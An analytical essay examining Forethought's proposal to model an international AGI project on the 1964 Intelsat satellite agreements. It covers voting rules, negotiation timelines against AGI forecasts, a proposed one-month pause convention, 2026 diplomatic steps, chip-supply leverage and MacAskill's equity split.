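# Forethought's Intelsat model for an international AGI project and its assumptions about timing

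## The 1964 satellite agreement and what Forethought took from it

Intelsat for AGI is a proposal for a US-led international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match the best people at nearly all paid mental work. It is modeled on Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States and mostly European partners founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites.

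The idea comes from Forethought, a research group that started in mid-2024 and works on how the world might handle the arrival of AI more capable than people. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (March 2025), by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar and co-founder William MacAskill, sets out the history and its lessons. In January 2026, Forethought included the report in a seven-piece collection, *The International AGI Project Series*. Forethought describes most of the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and as part of a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue.

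MacAskill alone wrote the central piece of the series, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which turns the Intelsat analogy into a design for an AGI project and ends with a draft treaty in plain English. He warns that the note is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The 2025 report covers what an international AGI project should look like if governments decide to have one. In the note, MacAskill goes further and tentatively concludes that such a project would be a good idea.

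The two documents also define AGI a little differently. The 2025 report defines it as one or more AI models that can match the most capable people on virtually every economically important cognitive task. MacAskill's 2026 note adds a cost condition, requiring the system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. It also drops the word "cognitive", so read literally, it includes physical work. An AI that could match a top engineer at ten times the engineer's salary would meet the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one. This difference matters because the draft treaty sets a renegotiation deadline that starts counting on the day AGI arrives.

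### How Intelsat worked

The 1964 agreement consists of a short treaty between governments and a longer commercial contract attached to it. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces both in full. Each government either signed the contract itself or named a telecommunications body to sign it. Britain's signatory was the Postmaster General, and the American signatory was the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had provided for in a 1962 law.

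Each signatory had a quota, a percentage that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The treaty's estimate of the cost of designing and building the system was $200 million, so the American quota of 61% came to $122 million, the British 8.4% to $16.8 million, and Vatican City's 0.05% to $100,000. Anyone who used the satellites paid a charge per unit of capacity. Intelsat's governing Committee generally had to set this charge high enough to cover running costs, repay the capital and give investors a return on it. Members received the repayments and return in proportion to their quotas. The charges therefore favored countries with a larger share of the investment than of the traffic, at the expense of heavy users with small stakes.

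Besides satellite service and a financial return, members could own and operate their own earth stations, which send and receive the signals. Their companies could also bid for Intelsat's contracts. The rule was to buy the best equipment at the best price, but when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, the managers tried to spread contracts among members in rough proportion to their quotas. Forethought's 2025 report says members also had free access to all inventions, technical data and information, which somewhat overstates what they got. Under the contract, members could use inventions arising from Intelsat's work without royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellite system. The clause also excluded anything to do with launchers, so the most sensitive technology, rockets that could also carry warheads, was outside the sharing arrangement from the start.

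As a signatory, COMSAT held the American quota and cast the American votes. It was also the manager, so it drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. Other companies competed for the work of building the satellites. COMSAT answered to the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which set policy and had to approve the launch programme and any contract over $500,000. COMSAT was a private company, but the US President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the general public held the other half.

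### The voting rules

Votes on the Committee equalled quotas, which were based on expected use of the system. The negotiators estimated that use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. According to a telegram in the U.S. State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, Soviet officials at talks in Geneva in June 1964 objected to an American majority that was based on telephone traffic and took little account of television.

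New members could join later, and everyone's quota would then shrink in proportion. But the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total, so the founders as a group would always keep at least 83%.

| | Votes at the start (%) | Votes if newcomers reached the 17% cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 2.3 |
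| Japan | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The 61.0% figure comes from the annex to the treaty. In the 2025 report, Hadshar and MacAskill put the American share at 60.1% and say it could never fall below 50.5%. These two figures are inconsistent, because 83% of 60.1 is 49.9, which is less than a majority. Using 61.0 instead gives 50.6, close to the minimum they report, so 60.1 is probably a mistake for 61.0. The correction doesn't affect their argument that the United States had a permanent majority and therefore a permanent veto.

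That majority let COMSAT win any ordinary vote alone, although a quorum required members with another 8.5 points to be present. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more votes, including those on the type of satellite, the main budget headings, large contracts, launches, the charges to users, the financial terms for new members and COMSAT's own fee. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, which meant 73.5 in total at the start. The other members together had only 39 points, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States, which needed 12.5 points from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had 3.75, 2.75 and 2.0 points, or 8.5 in total, so even with all three the United States needed another four points, which only European members could supply.

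If the Committee had not agreed after sixty days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the four non-European founders could now go ahead over the objections of all of Europe. Britain, with 8.4, was a tenth of a point short of meeting the requirement alone. The lower requirement applied only to the choice of satellite for the first global system and to budgets, contracts and launches for the early phases. User charges and the terms for new members always required the full 12.5.

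Hadshar and MacAskill take the 12.5-point rule to mean that the United States always needed some European votes on important matters. That is right for the founding membership, but it could change as countries from outside Europe joined. Once these newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could combine with Canada, Australia and Japan to reach 12.5 points without European votes. Dilution also pushed the combined share of those three countries below 8.5 points, so the sixty-day route came to require votes from another member. It is hard to tell how much this mattered day to day, since the Committee took most of its decisions unanimously. The thresholds probably influenced decisions mainly because each side knew what would happen if negotiations failed.

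### What changed in 1973, and the end of the organisation

The 1964 terms were temporary, and the signatories had promised to negotiate permanent ones by a target date of 1 January 1970. Abbott Washburn, who took part in the later talks, recalls in COMSAT History that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States", and that the issue was whether and how to internationalise it. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

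The United States lost its majority and its guaranteed veto under the new treaty (DIPublico, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, 1971). No member of the new Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the satellites, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors. A substantive decision now needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their voting weight. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but not the second. COMSAT also lost the management of the system, though it stayed on under contract for six more years.

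The 1973 terms also restricted competition less. The interim agreements had barred regional satellite systems. Under the new terms, a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid technical interference and "significant economic harm", but Intelsat could only make recommendations.

Competition eventually ended the intergovernmental Intelsat. Domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Rival satellite companies complained that Intelsat's intergovernmental status gave it unfair advantages, as the U.S. Congress heard at a House hearing in 2005. But many of Intelsat's own members believed that its intergovernmental structure and its duty to serve every country at the same prices were holding it back, according to *Competition in International Satellite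 Communications*, by GAO, the congressional auditor. When competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, equal pricing meant it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the original American motive for the arrangement. Congress called for full privatisation in a 2000 law (later reviewed in GAO 2005), and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

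### The lessons Hadshar and MacAskill draw

Forethought focuses mostly on Intelsat's early years, and its main claim about that period is that Intelsat is a proof of concept. Several countries together built a commercially and strategically important technology, and the project broadly did what its founders wanted. Forethought's 2025 report cites global coverage by 1969, a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade (with some help from a US ban on launching rival satellites), and a Soviet competitor, Intersputnik, that arrived only in 1971 and stayed tiny.

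This is decent evidence that such a project can work, but weaker evidence that sharing control caused the success. COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite before the 1964 agreements, so the 1965 launch depended little on the other members. Intelsat missed the treaty's late-1967 goal for basic global coverage by more than a year. It is also only one case, and the United States had a technological lead that no other country could challenge.

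Hadshar and MacAskill also argue that a multilateral project can leave both the United States and its allies better off than an American project would. The United States could have gone ahead alone with satellites. It had the technology, and COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in June 1964, which matched the treaty's estimate of the whole system's cost. The United States chose partners anyway, mainly for Cold War prestige and influence. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they could not, and negotiated for access to the technology and a say in how Intelsat was run. The most persuasive part of the case is that the United States gave up some control without having to. Strictly, though, this shows only what American officials expected to gain in the early 1960s, and by 1973 they were working under much less favourable terms.

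Earlier writers mostly compared an international AGI project to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Hadshar and MacAskill look to Intelsat instead because the Manhattan Project made a weapon and CERN does science, while AGI is a general-purpose technology whose main uses will probably be commercial. A commercial project has to settle who provides the capital, who gets the profits, what customers pay and which companies win the work, questions that a bomb programme or a laboratory can largely avoid. The 1964 Intelsat agreements include clauses on nearly all of them.

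The comparison depends on the premise that AGI will be mainly commercial. Governments could keep military satellites separate because armed forces built their own systems, and the 1973 agreement expressly excluded separate satellites used solely for national security. It is harder to see how to draw that line for AGI, since the same AI model might do a company's accounts and plan a cyberattack. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that military uses will matter more for AGI than they did for satellites, and that this makes a joint project more difficult. They suggest a small membership, perhaps with full access to the technology for the founders only, and have some hope that AI could help check that nobody uses the shared models for military purposes. They think the Intelsat model can still work despite this problem. That conclusion seems to me too quick for the general case, but more reasonable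 for a few close allies who already share secrets.

Forethought does not argue that governments should build AGI together, or that centralising its development is wise. If centralisation is both unwise and avoidable, it writes, the Intelsat model is moot. It presents Intelsat as a useful addition to the list of possible models, but not as clearly better than CERN or the Manhattan Project. In 2025 it also left the practical design open, including who should belong, how to weight the votes, how to share the benefits and how to make members keep their promises. MacAskill tries to answer those questions in his draft treaty.

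## Could the deal be struck before a crisis?

When Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, the United States had not discussed a shared satellite system with any other country and had hardly thought about what form it might take, but two years later it had a signed treaty. In Forethought's 2025 report, Hadshar and MacAskill treat that speed as one of the main lessons for AGI. If AGI arrives within a few years, governments will have little time to set up a joint project. Even if AGI is further off, they think speed may matter, so that a joint project is in place before some worse arrangement.

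### Why the 1964 agreement came quickly

American impatience was one reason Intelsat was set up quickly. The United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites, so a global network offered an early win. It also wanted to act before AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which had told the federal regulator in summer 1960 that it planned a global satellite system. Officials expected AT&T's system to serve mainly rich countries, because most traffic ran between the United States and Europe. Plans for new transatlantic cables by 1966 also threatened to leave Intelsat with too few customers, so the government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites wherever either would work. Hadshar and MacAskill think fear of a rival Soviet network mattered much less, since American officials knew that the Soviet Union was behind in communications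 satellites.

The small number of parties also helped. Within a month of the Act, the US government had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. It feared that the Soviet Union would stall negotiations, and it expected a UN forum to favor one vote per country over weighted voting. Most of the resistance would probably come from European governments with colonial cable and radio networks to protect, and the Americans preferred to deal with them directly. The Europeans then bargained as a bloc, which strengthened their position but also spared the United States separate negotiations with each country. Canada, Japan and Australia joined at American insistence, as a counterweight to the Europeans.

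MacAskill's design for AGI follows the same approach, with nine founding members who would invite others to join afterwards. China is not among the founders, which is a drawback, and Hadshar and MacAskill accept that including it could reduce racing and the risk of war. Leaving the main rival, the Soviet Union, out of Intelsat did little harm because it had no strong need for an international satellite system, but China has much more reason to care about AGI.

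### Early control in exchange for later influence

Because the 1964 terms were temporary, governments could sign without settling how Intelsat should work in the long run. The definitive arrangements were to be open to all states, with every party having a say.

The promise to renegotiate was largely a concession to Europe. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms for a few years and bargain from a stronger position later. The American negotiators saw the promise as what they had to give in return for initial control, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

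The US government was willing to make concessions because the decisions it cared about most came early, above all the choice of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. The medium-altitude satellites AT&T was working on were a more mature technology and would probably have produced an international system soonest. But that system needed more satellites and much more expensive ground stations, which made it a poor fit for developing countries. The government got the geostationary system it wanted, and once Intelsat had built it, a smaller American vote mattered less.

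Hadshar and MacAskill think the United States might make a similar trade over AGI, taking strong control of important early decisions and accepting less influence later. They add that it may be less willing if its dominance increases over time. A country that expects to be stronger next year gains by waiting. A promise to renegotiate is little use to allies that expect to be weaker when the talks begin. They should then ask for permanent terms at once, and postponing those terms would no longer save time as it did in 1964.

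MacAskill's draft treaty keeps interim terms anyway. Members would have to agree definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. He also wants the first terms to be interim so that major decisions aren't locked in too soon. Forethought's summary of a companion note, *AGI and World Government*, says the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and recommends explicitly interim arrangements partly for that reason. That's sensible, but it doesn't make the allies more willing to sign. Five years is also a long time to leave the terms open if one member is rapidly gaining power.

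### The calendar and the forecasts

The dates in Forethought's chronology give the following intervals.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment to law | May 1961 to August 1962 | 15 months |
| Law to signature | August 1962 to August 1964 | 24 months |
| Signature to first satellite | August 1964 to April 1965 | 8 months |
| Signature to global coverage | August 1964 to 1969 | about 5 years |
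| Start of definitive talks to final text | February 1969 to May 1971 | 27 months |
| Final text to entry into force | May 1971 to February 1973 | 21 months |

The joint talks took only six of the 24 months between the law and the signing. Britain and Canada asked for the first discussions, in September 1962. European governments then spent much of the time before the joint talks getting organised, meeting among themselves in May, July and November 1963 to decide whether and how to join. The United States, the European bloc and the other three countries first met in Rome in February 1964, and they signed in August after final negotiations in Washington. This sequence supports one part of MacAskill's plan, in which a small group of democracies forms a coalition before striking an agreement with the United States.

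If Congress passed a law in December 2026 and talks followed at the same pace, governments would sign in December 2028. That would probably be too late if the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is right. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by some point in 2027, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the 2025 report's definition of AGI. Even if talks started now and took only six months, they would end in June 2027.

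The forecast relies heavily on one assessment of one company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Such a large error is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also a reason not to rely too heavily on the new dates.

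Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher interviewed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. That would leave time for the entire sequence from Kennedy's public commitment to the definitive agreements, which took eleven years and nine months and would now end in September 2038. But Erdil also sees a 10–20% chance that within three years there will be an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Even on Erdil's figures, then, a treaty signed in December 2028 has a real chance of coming too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of an explosion in that period above 50%. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field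 by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself through better software while computing power stays fixed. The answer also affects whether the 1964 trade could work again. If it does keep improving this way, the leading country's advantage would probably widen fast, and the United States would have less reason to make concessions just as the time to reach a deal was running out. If progress is slower, the allies could reasonably hope to catch up, as the Europeans hoped to in 1964.

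### After a shock, before deployment

Governments signed the Intelsat agreements eight months before Intelsat's first satellite launched, so in one sense they made the deal in advance. But the technology already existed. The United States had launched a communications satellite in 1958, and Telstar had relayed live television in July 1962. The political decision also followed the shock of Yuri Gagarin becoming the first person in space on 12 April 1961. Two days later Kennedy asked aides what could be done to win the space race, and on 25 May he committed the country to a moon landing and a global satellite system.

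The six weeks from Gagarin's flight to that speech look less surprising because the idea was already in circulation. In autumn 1960, a staff report commissioned by Lyndon Johnson had called on the government to create a global system. After Gagarin's flight, Johnson submitted another report that recommended one, and Kennedy accepted it with few changes. But nobody had a serious plan for the international side, and federal departments spent part of 1961 arguing over whether the system should have private or public owners. Getting from Gagarin's flight to a signed treaty took forty months. If the AGI equivalent of that flight came tomorrow, the same delay would push the signing into 2030.

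This history fits MacAskill's advice on timing fairly well. In Forethought's 2026 note, he argues that people should work out the best version of an international project now, whether or not such a project is a good idea, in case an event suddenly changes political sentiment and leaders move quickly. The draft treaty is an attempt to have a version ready.

MacAskill also thinks a lot depends on what American leaders believe. They might see AI as a very big deal, but only on the scale of electricity, flight or the internet. Or they might take an intelligence explosion seriously, which for him could mean a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year, or an economy that doubles every year. Leaders who expect an explosion would accept much larger sacrifices, and other countries would be more likely to take extreme steps to avoid being left behind. He therefore thinks a joint project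 is more likely if leaders expect an explosion, but that they will probably hold something close to the more modest view.

These two judgements are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that leaders come to expect an explosion, and that a project is five times as likely if they do. About two-thirds of the total chance of a project would then come from the case where leaders expect an explosion, even though that case is less likely. This helps explain why MacAskill suggests making political leaders more aware that an explosion is possible.

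### A one-month pause at a threshold

A separate proposal by MacAskill would fix the trigger for negotiations in advance and leave most of their content for later. The trigger would be a threshold that marks the beginning of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guides. The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and hold an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, and did not steal model weights (the files that contain a trained AI model) or commit other aggressive acts. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital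 beings. The United States would probably still have the final say.

If the pause came too late, AI might already be close to taking over, or one country might be so far ahead that others had lost their leverage. MacAskill's examples of leverage include refusing to supply essential equipment and even nuclear retaliation. If the pause came too early, politicians would not yet see an intelligence explosion as near, and AI would be less useful in the deliberations. There may be no moment that avoids both problems, because politicians might not be convinced until they see one country racing ahead. People who follow AI closely also disagree on the timing. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement.

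One objection MacAskill considers is that the United States might prefer to press ahead and take all the power. He replies that a pause would make theft, supply cutoffs and pre-emptive attacks less likely, and that current leaders have reason to fear an upheaval they can't predict. Another objection is that the treaties might mean little if the United States soon became powerful enough to ignore them. He answers that it might keep its word anyway, and that the treaties could include enforcement, for example by requiring that further AI development go through an international collaboration. The suggestion that the United States might keep its word is mostly hope. Enforcement of the kind he describes would need a joint project much like Intelsat for AGI, so the convention could lead to such a project but is hardly a substitute for preparing one.

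The plan would not help if the explosion took only days or weeks, unless governments had already agreed to start the pause automatically, but MacAskill considers such a fast explosion very unlikely. The plan might also fail if the leading country were only a few months ahead, and it would give countries that are behind an extra month to steal model weights. MacAskill expects a lead of more than a month and thinks most countries would gain more from the convention than from theft. He considers immediate regulation the strongest alternative, but thinks it would lose the benefits of better information, AI assistance and wider political support.

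A month is very short compared with the Intelsat negotiations in 1964, which took six months of joint talks for a single technology, even with many of the hard questions postponed. MacAskill points out that much of the work on a new country's constitution often happens before the constitutional convention, and that the delegates could extend the pause. The month would then be mainly a deadline, and success would depend on governments doing the drafting beforehand. Forethought describes the plan as potentially feasible if agreements come quickly enough, but says it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

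One commenter on the proposal asked what would happen if no intelligence explosion came. Governments might wait for it and neglect dangers that build up gradually, or the panel might declare it too early. The same commenter expected many world leaders to dismiss the treaty as a waste of time, but noted that some countries might make larger concessions because they think they will never have to honour them. This weakens the idea that leaders must believe in an intelligence explosion before they will agree to a deal. A sceptical government may sign away a share of profits that it never expects to exist. But it might want to back out once the profits are real, so early promises of this kind would need strong enforcement.

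### What governments did in 2026

Some people would put domestic rules first. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees no current path to global AI governance, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the weakening of international institutions. It is also unclear how anyone could enforce limits on AI worldwide without monitoring all its uses. Ball does not oppose diplomacy, but expects only narrow windows for cooperation. The United States could best use them if it already had working practices that other countries could copy. Ball proposes that private bodies certify AI developers, who would volunteer in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

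The history of Intelsat gives this view some support. Congress created COMSAT first, so a working American institution was available to join the treaty and run the system. But the 1962 law also directed COMSAT to work with other countries, so the domestic step already had an international purpose. Ball and MacAskill both expect opportunities to be brief. They differ mostly over whether to prepare domestic practices or a treaty, and a government could do both.

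The White House accord of September 2026 is domestic and lacks that international purpose. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No other government takes part, and the companies keep building their own systems. Despite its name, the accord looks more like the work of a government that expects a very important technology than of one preparing for an intelligence explosion.

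The diplomatic steps of that autumn involved more countries but were also far from joint development, and they are hard to trace to a single event like Gagarin's flight. In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*. These steps could lower the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, but the two countries remain competitors.

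The Paris Call of 9 November is a closer match in membership, since its six signatory countries include France and Canada, but the United States did not sign. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common risk limits. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres asked for joint management of the risks, under which each country or company would still develop AI for itself. Countries would also have to negotiate the framework in the kind of worldwide forum that the United States avoided in 1962 to save time.

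## What the United States would gain and what it would give up

No ally put serious pressure on the United States to share its satellite system. In Forethought's 2025 report, Hadshar and MacAskill attribute the decision to what American officials hoped to gain. Besides an early win in the space race, officials wanted a propaganda victory, which they could hardly get by imposing a system on everyone else. They also wanted to reach developing countries first, to keep them from turning communist, spread American culture and loosen their economic ties to the former colonial powers. An AT&T system would have served few of those countries. AT&T also traditionally negotiated with foreign governments itself, and the State Department did not want a company running such politically important talks. Officials were also wary of monopoly. The Kennedy administration expected AT&T to squeeze out competitors,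 and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the 1962 law as "aimed squarely at AT&T".

Official papers support much of this account. Papers later published by the U.S. State Department list eight U.S. objectives for the Rome talks of February 1964, including service to poorer countries and a system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership". Siddiqi (2025), in *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, a review of a history of the period, is more sceptical about the concern for poorer countries and suggests that the United States may have offered them small favours in return for legal rules that kept it in control for decades. Many poorer countries resisted, and in 1976 several claimed that their territory extended up to geostationary orbit. Either way, the United States expected to gain influence and gave away little.

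Forethought claims that founding a joint project lets governments steer a technology, but the satellite design is one of its weaker examples. Hadshar and MacAskill write that the government successfully pushed for geostationary satellites, and that the military wanted them too. But in early 1964 COMSAT had not chosen an orbit and planned to decide in September 1965. In May 1964, Chet Holifield, who chaired a House subcommittee on military operations, told President Johnson that the Pentagon had long been ready to build a medium-altitude system, and that geostationary satellites would not meet its specifications. According to Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, COMSAT turned down a joint medium-orbit offer from AT&T and RCA for several reasons, including cost. So although the government did set out to stop an AT&T monopoly, the choice of the better, geostationary orbit was partly a commercial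 decision by COMSAT.

The United States could build the satellites alone, but it also needed some foreign consent. Transatlantic calls need equipment at both ends, so other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them. An international body with one vote per country allocated the radio frequencies. An American company can train an AI model at home and sell it to Americans without asking any other government, so the case for sharing AGI has to depend on different gains.

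### What the United States would get

In Forethought's 2026 note, MacAskill proposes an international project with a monopoly on AGI development, which the United States would largely control. The other countries would share the cost, supply talent, help secure the chips and act as a check on abuses of power.

Whether the United States would save money depends on the alternative. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States, with 52%, would pay $520 billion. This is cheaper than a purely American government project, but private companies pay for AI development today, so it would be a large new expense for the taxpayer. MacAskill also wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project decisively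 ahead. If a run were three times as large, the American share would be $1.56 trillion, more than the $1 trillion the United States would have paid to fund the original run by itself. The larger run would give the project a bigger lead, and so more room to slow down at dangerous moments.

An international project could plausibly attract more talent, but the effect is hard to measure. Foreign researchers might not want to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. Some American researchers might also be reluctant to work for their government or to accept strict security rules, and MacAskill thinks an international project could persuade them to join.

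Chips are the most concrete gain. The project could get the best ones first, in guaranteed quantities, and perhaps be the only buyer of sufficiently advanced chips. Governments could promise years in advance to buy in bulk, which would give manufacturers a reason to expand. Governments could also require better cyber-defences at the factories.

MacAskill counts checks on power as a gain for the United States as well. They would protect Americans from a government that used AGI to entrench itself. But the treaty would restrain the president who signed it, so this benefit may not have much influence on the negotiations.

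### What the allies could threaten

MacAskill also lists ways other countries could pressure the United States. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold AI chips or the machines that make them, or sell to China instead. Governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. They could build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. With more time, they could threaten to race ahead with fewer safety precautions or to sell model weights to China. Some might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

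He admits that many of these steps are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but argues that governments would behave very differently if they knew that AGI was close and that another country's success could leave them powerless. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control the vast majority of what happened. He says this was true of Intelsat in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the note.

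The Intelsat comparison doesn't support MacAskill's argument much. The United States had decided to share its system for its own reasons before the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival. This shows that a dominant country may make concessions without a credible threat, but not that weak threats produce them. Nor are all of MacAskill's requests small, since he also wants foreign leaders to have kill switches for the project's data centres.

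The proposed coalition also lacks some of the countries that could make the threats work. Its eight members besides the United States are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Airbus began as a joint venture of France, Germany, Spain and Britain, but France and Spain are not on the list. Germany and the Netherlands cannot close the European market by themselves, because the European Union sets their trade policy, and MacAskill lists the EU only as a possible later member.

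Taiwan is the most important absence from the founding group. MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could invest later under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for providing chip factories. The 2025 report names two suppliers that the United States cannot currently replace. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. Excluding Taiwan may be a sensible concession to China, but it deprives the coalition of one of its two strongest sources of leverage.

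### How far the dependence on Taiwan has faded

Hadshar and MacAskill note that American dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. TSMC's factories in Arizona are the main test of whether it can build that industry.

| Arizona factory | Status in the latest reports |
|---|---|
| First | Making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 |
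| Second | 3-nanometre production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due to arrive from September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December 2026, with no public production date |

The share of chips that work at TSMC's first Arizona factory is comparable to that in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. The factory can also make AI chips, and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground 1.4nm Taichung Fab on Nov. 5* (2025) mentions the first Arizona wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TSMC has brought the second factory forward from 2028 because American customers wanted it sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) covers the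 status of the third and fourth factories.

The total investment is less clear. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) puts it at $265 billion, while Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) reports a new pledge that could raise it to $365 billion.

Even so, Taiwan will matter for years. TSMC expects only about 30% of its output at 2 nanometres and below to come from Arizona once the factories it has announced are complete, and it plans to start mass production of 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan in the second half of 2028. The Arizona factories will also need ASML's machines, so the Dutch threat should last longer than the Taiwanese one.

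The chips already in American data centres may matter more than any of this. A cut-off would slow the arrival of new chips but leave the installed ones running. MacAskill expects allies to become willing to make extreme threats when AGI is close, but by then the United States may own enough chips to finish building it. The threat to cut off chips would be strongest some years earlier, when hardly any government would dare to make it.

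### Who would hold the shares and votes

MacAskill's equity split is as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| All countries in good standing | 10 |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23 |

A country is in good standing if it trains no very large AI models without permission and doesn't attack members. Half of the 10% would go to these countries in equal parts, and the other half in proportion to population. A country with a sixth of the world's people would get less than 1% of the total, so it would have to buy more shares to get a seat on the board of governors, which requires more than 1% of the investment.

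Votes would follow equity, and most questions would need only a simple majority. The United States would hold that majority, so it could decide those questions alone and block any decision. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include what values and rules to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. Under Intelsat's 1964 rules, the United States needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from its partners to decide important matters.

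The two-thirds vote may be a much weaker check than it looks, because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% of the equity on sale, only 77% of the total could vote, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of that voting equity, just over two-thirds. The next table extends this calculation using MacAskill's published terms. He doesn't say whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, so the table covers both cases.

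| Who buys the 23% | US share if the 10% votes | US share if the 10% doesn't vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points before the United States reached two-thirds alone if the 10% votes, or at least 12 if it doesn't. The project would sell these shares in stages. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would start with 67.5% or 77.6%, while the project was choosing its AI company and setting the first rules for its models.

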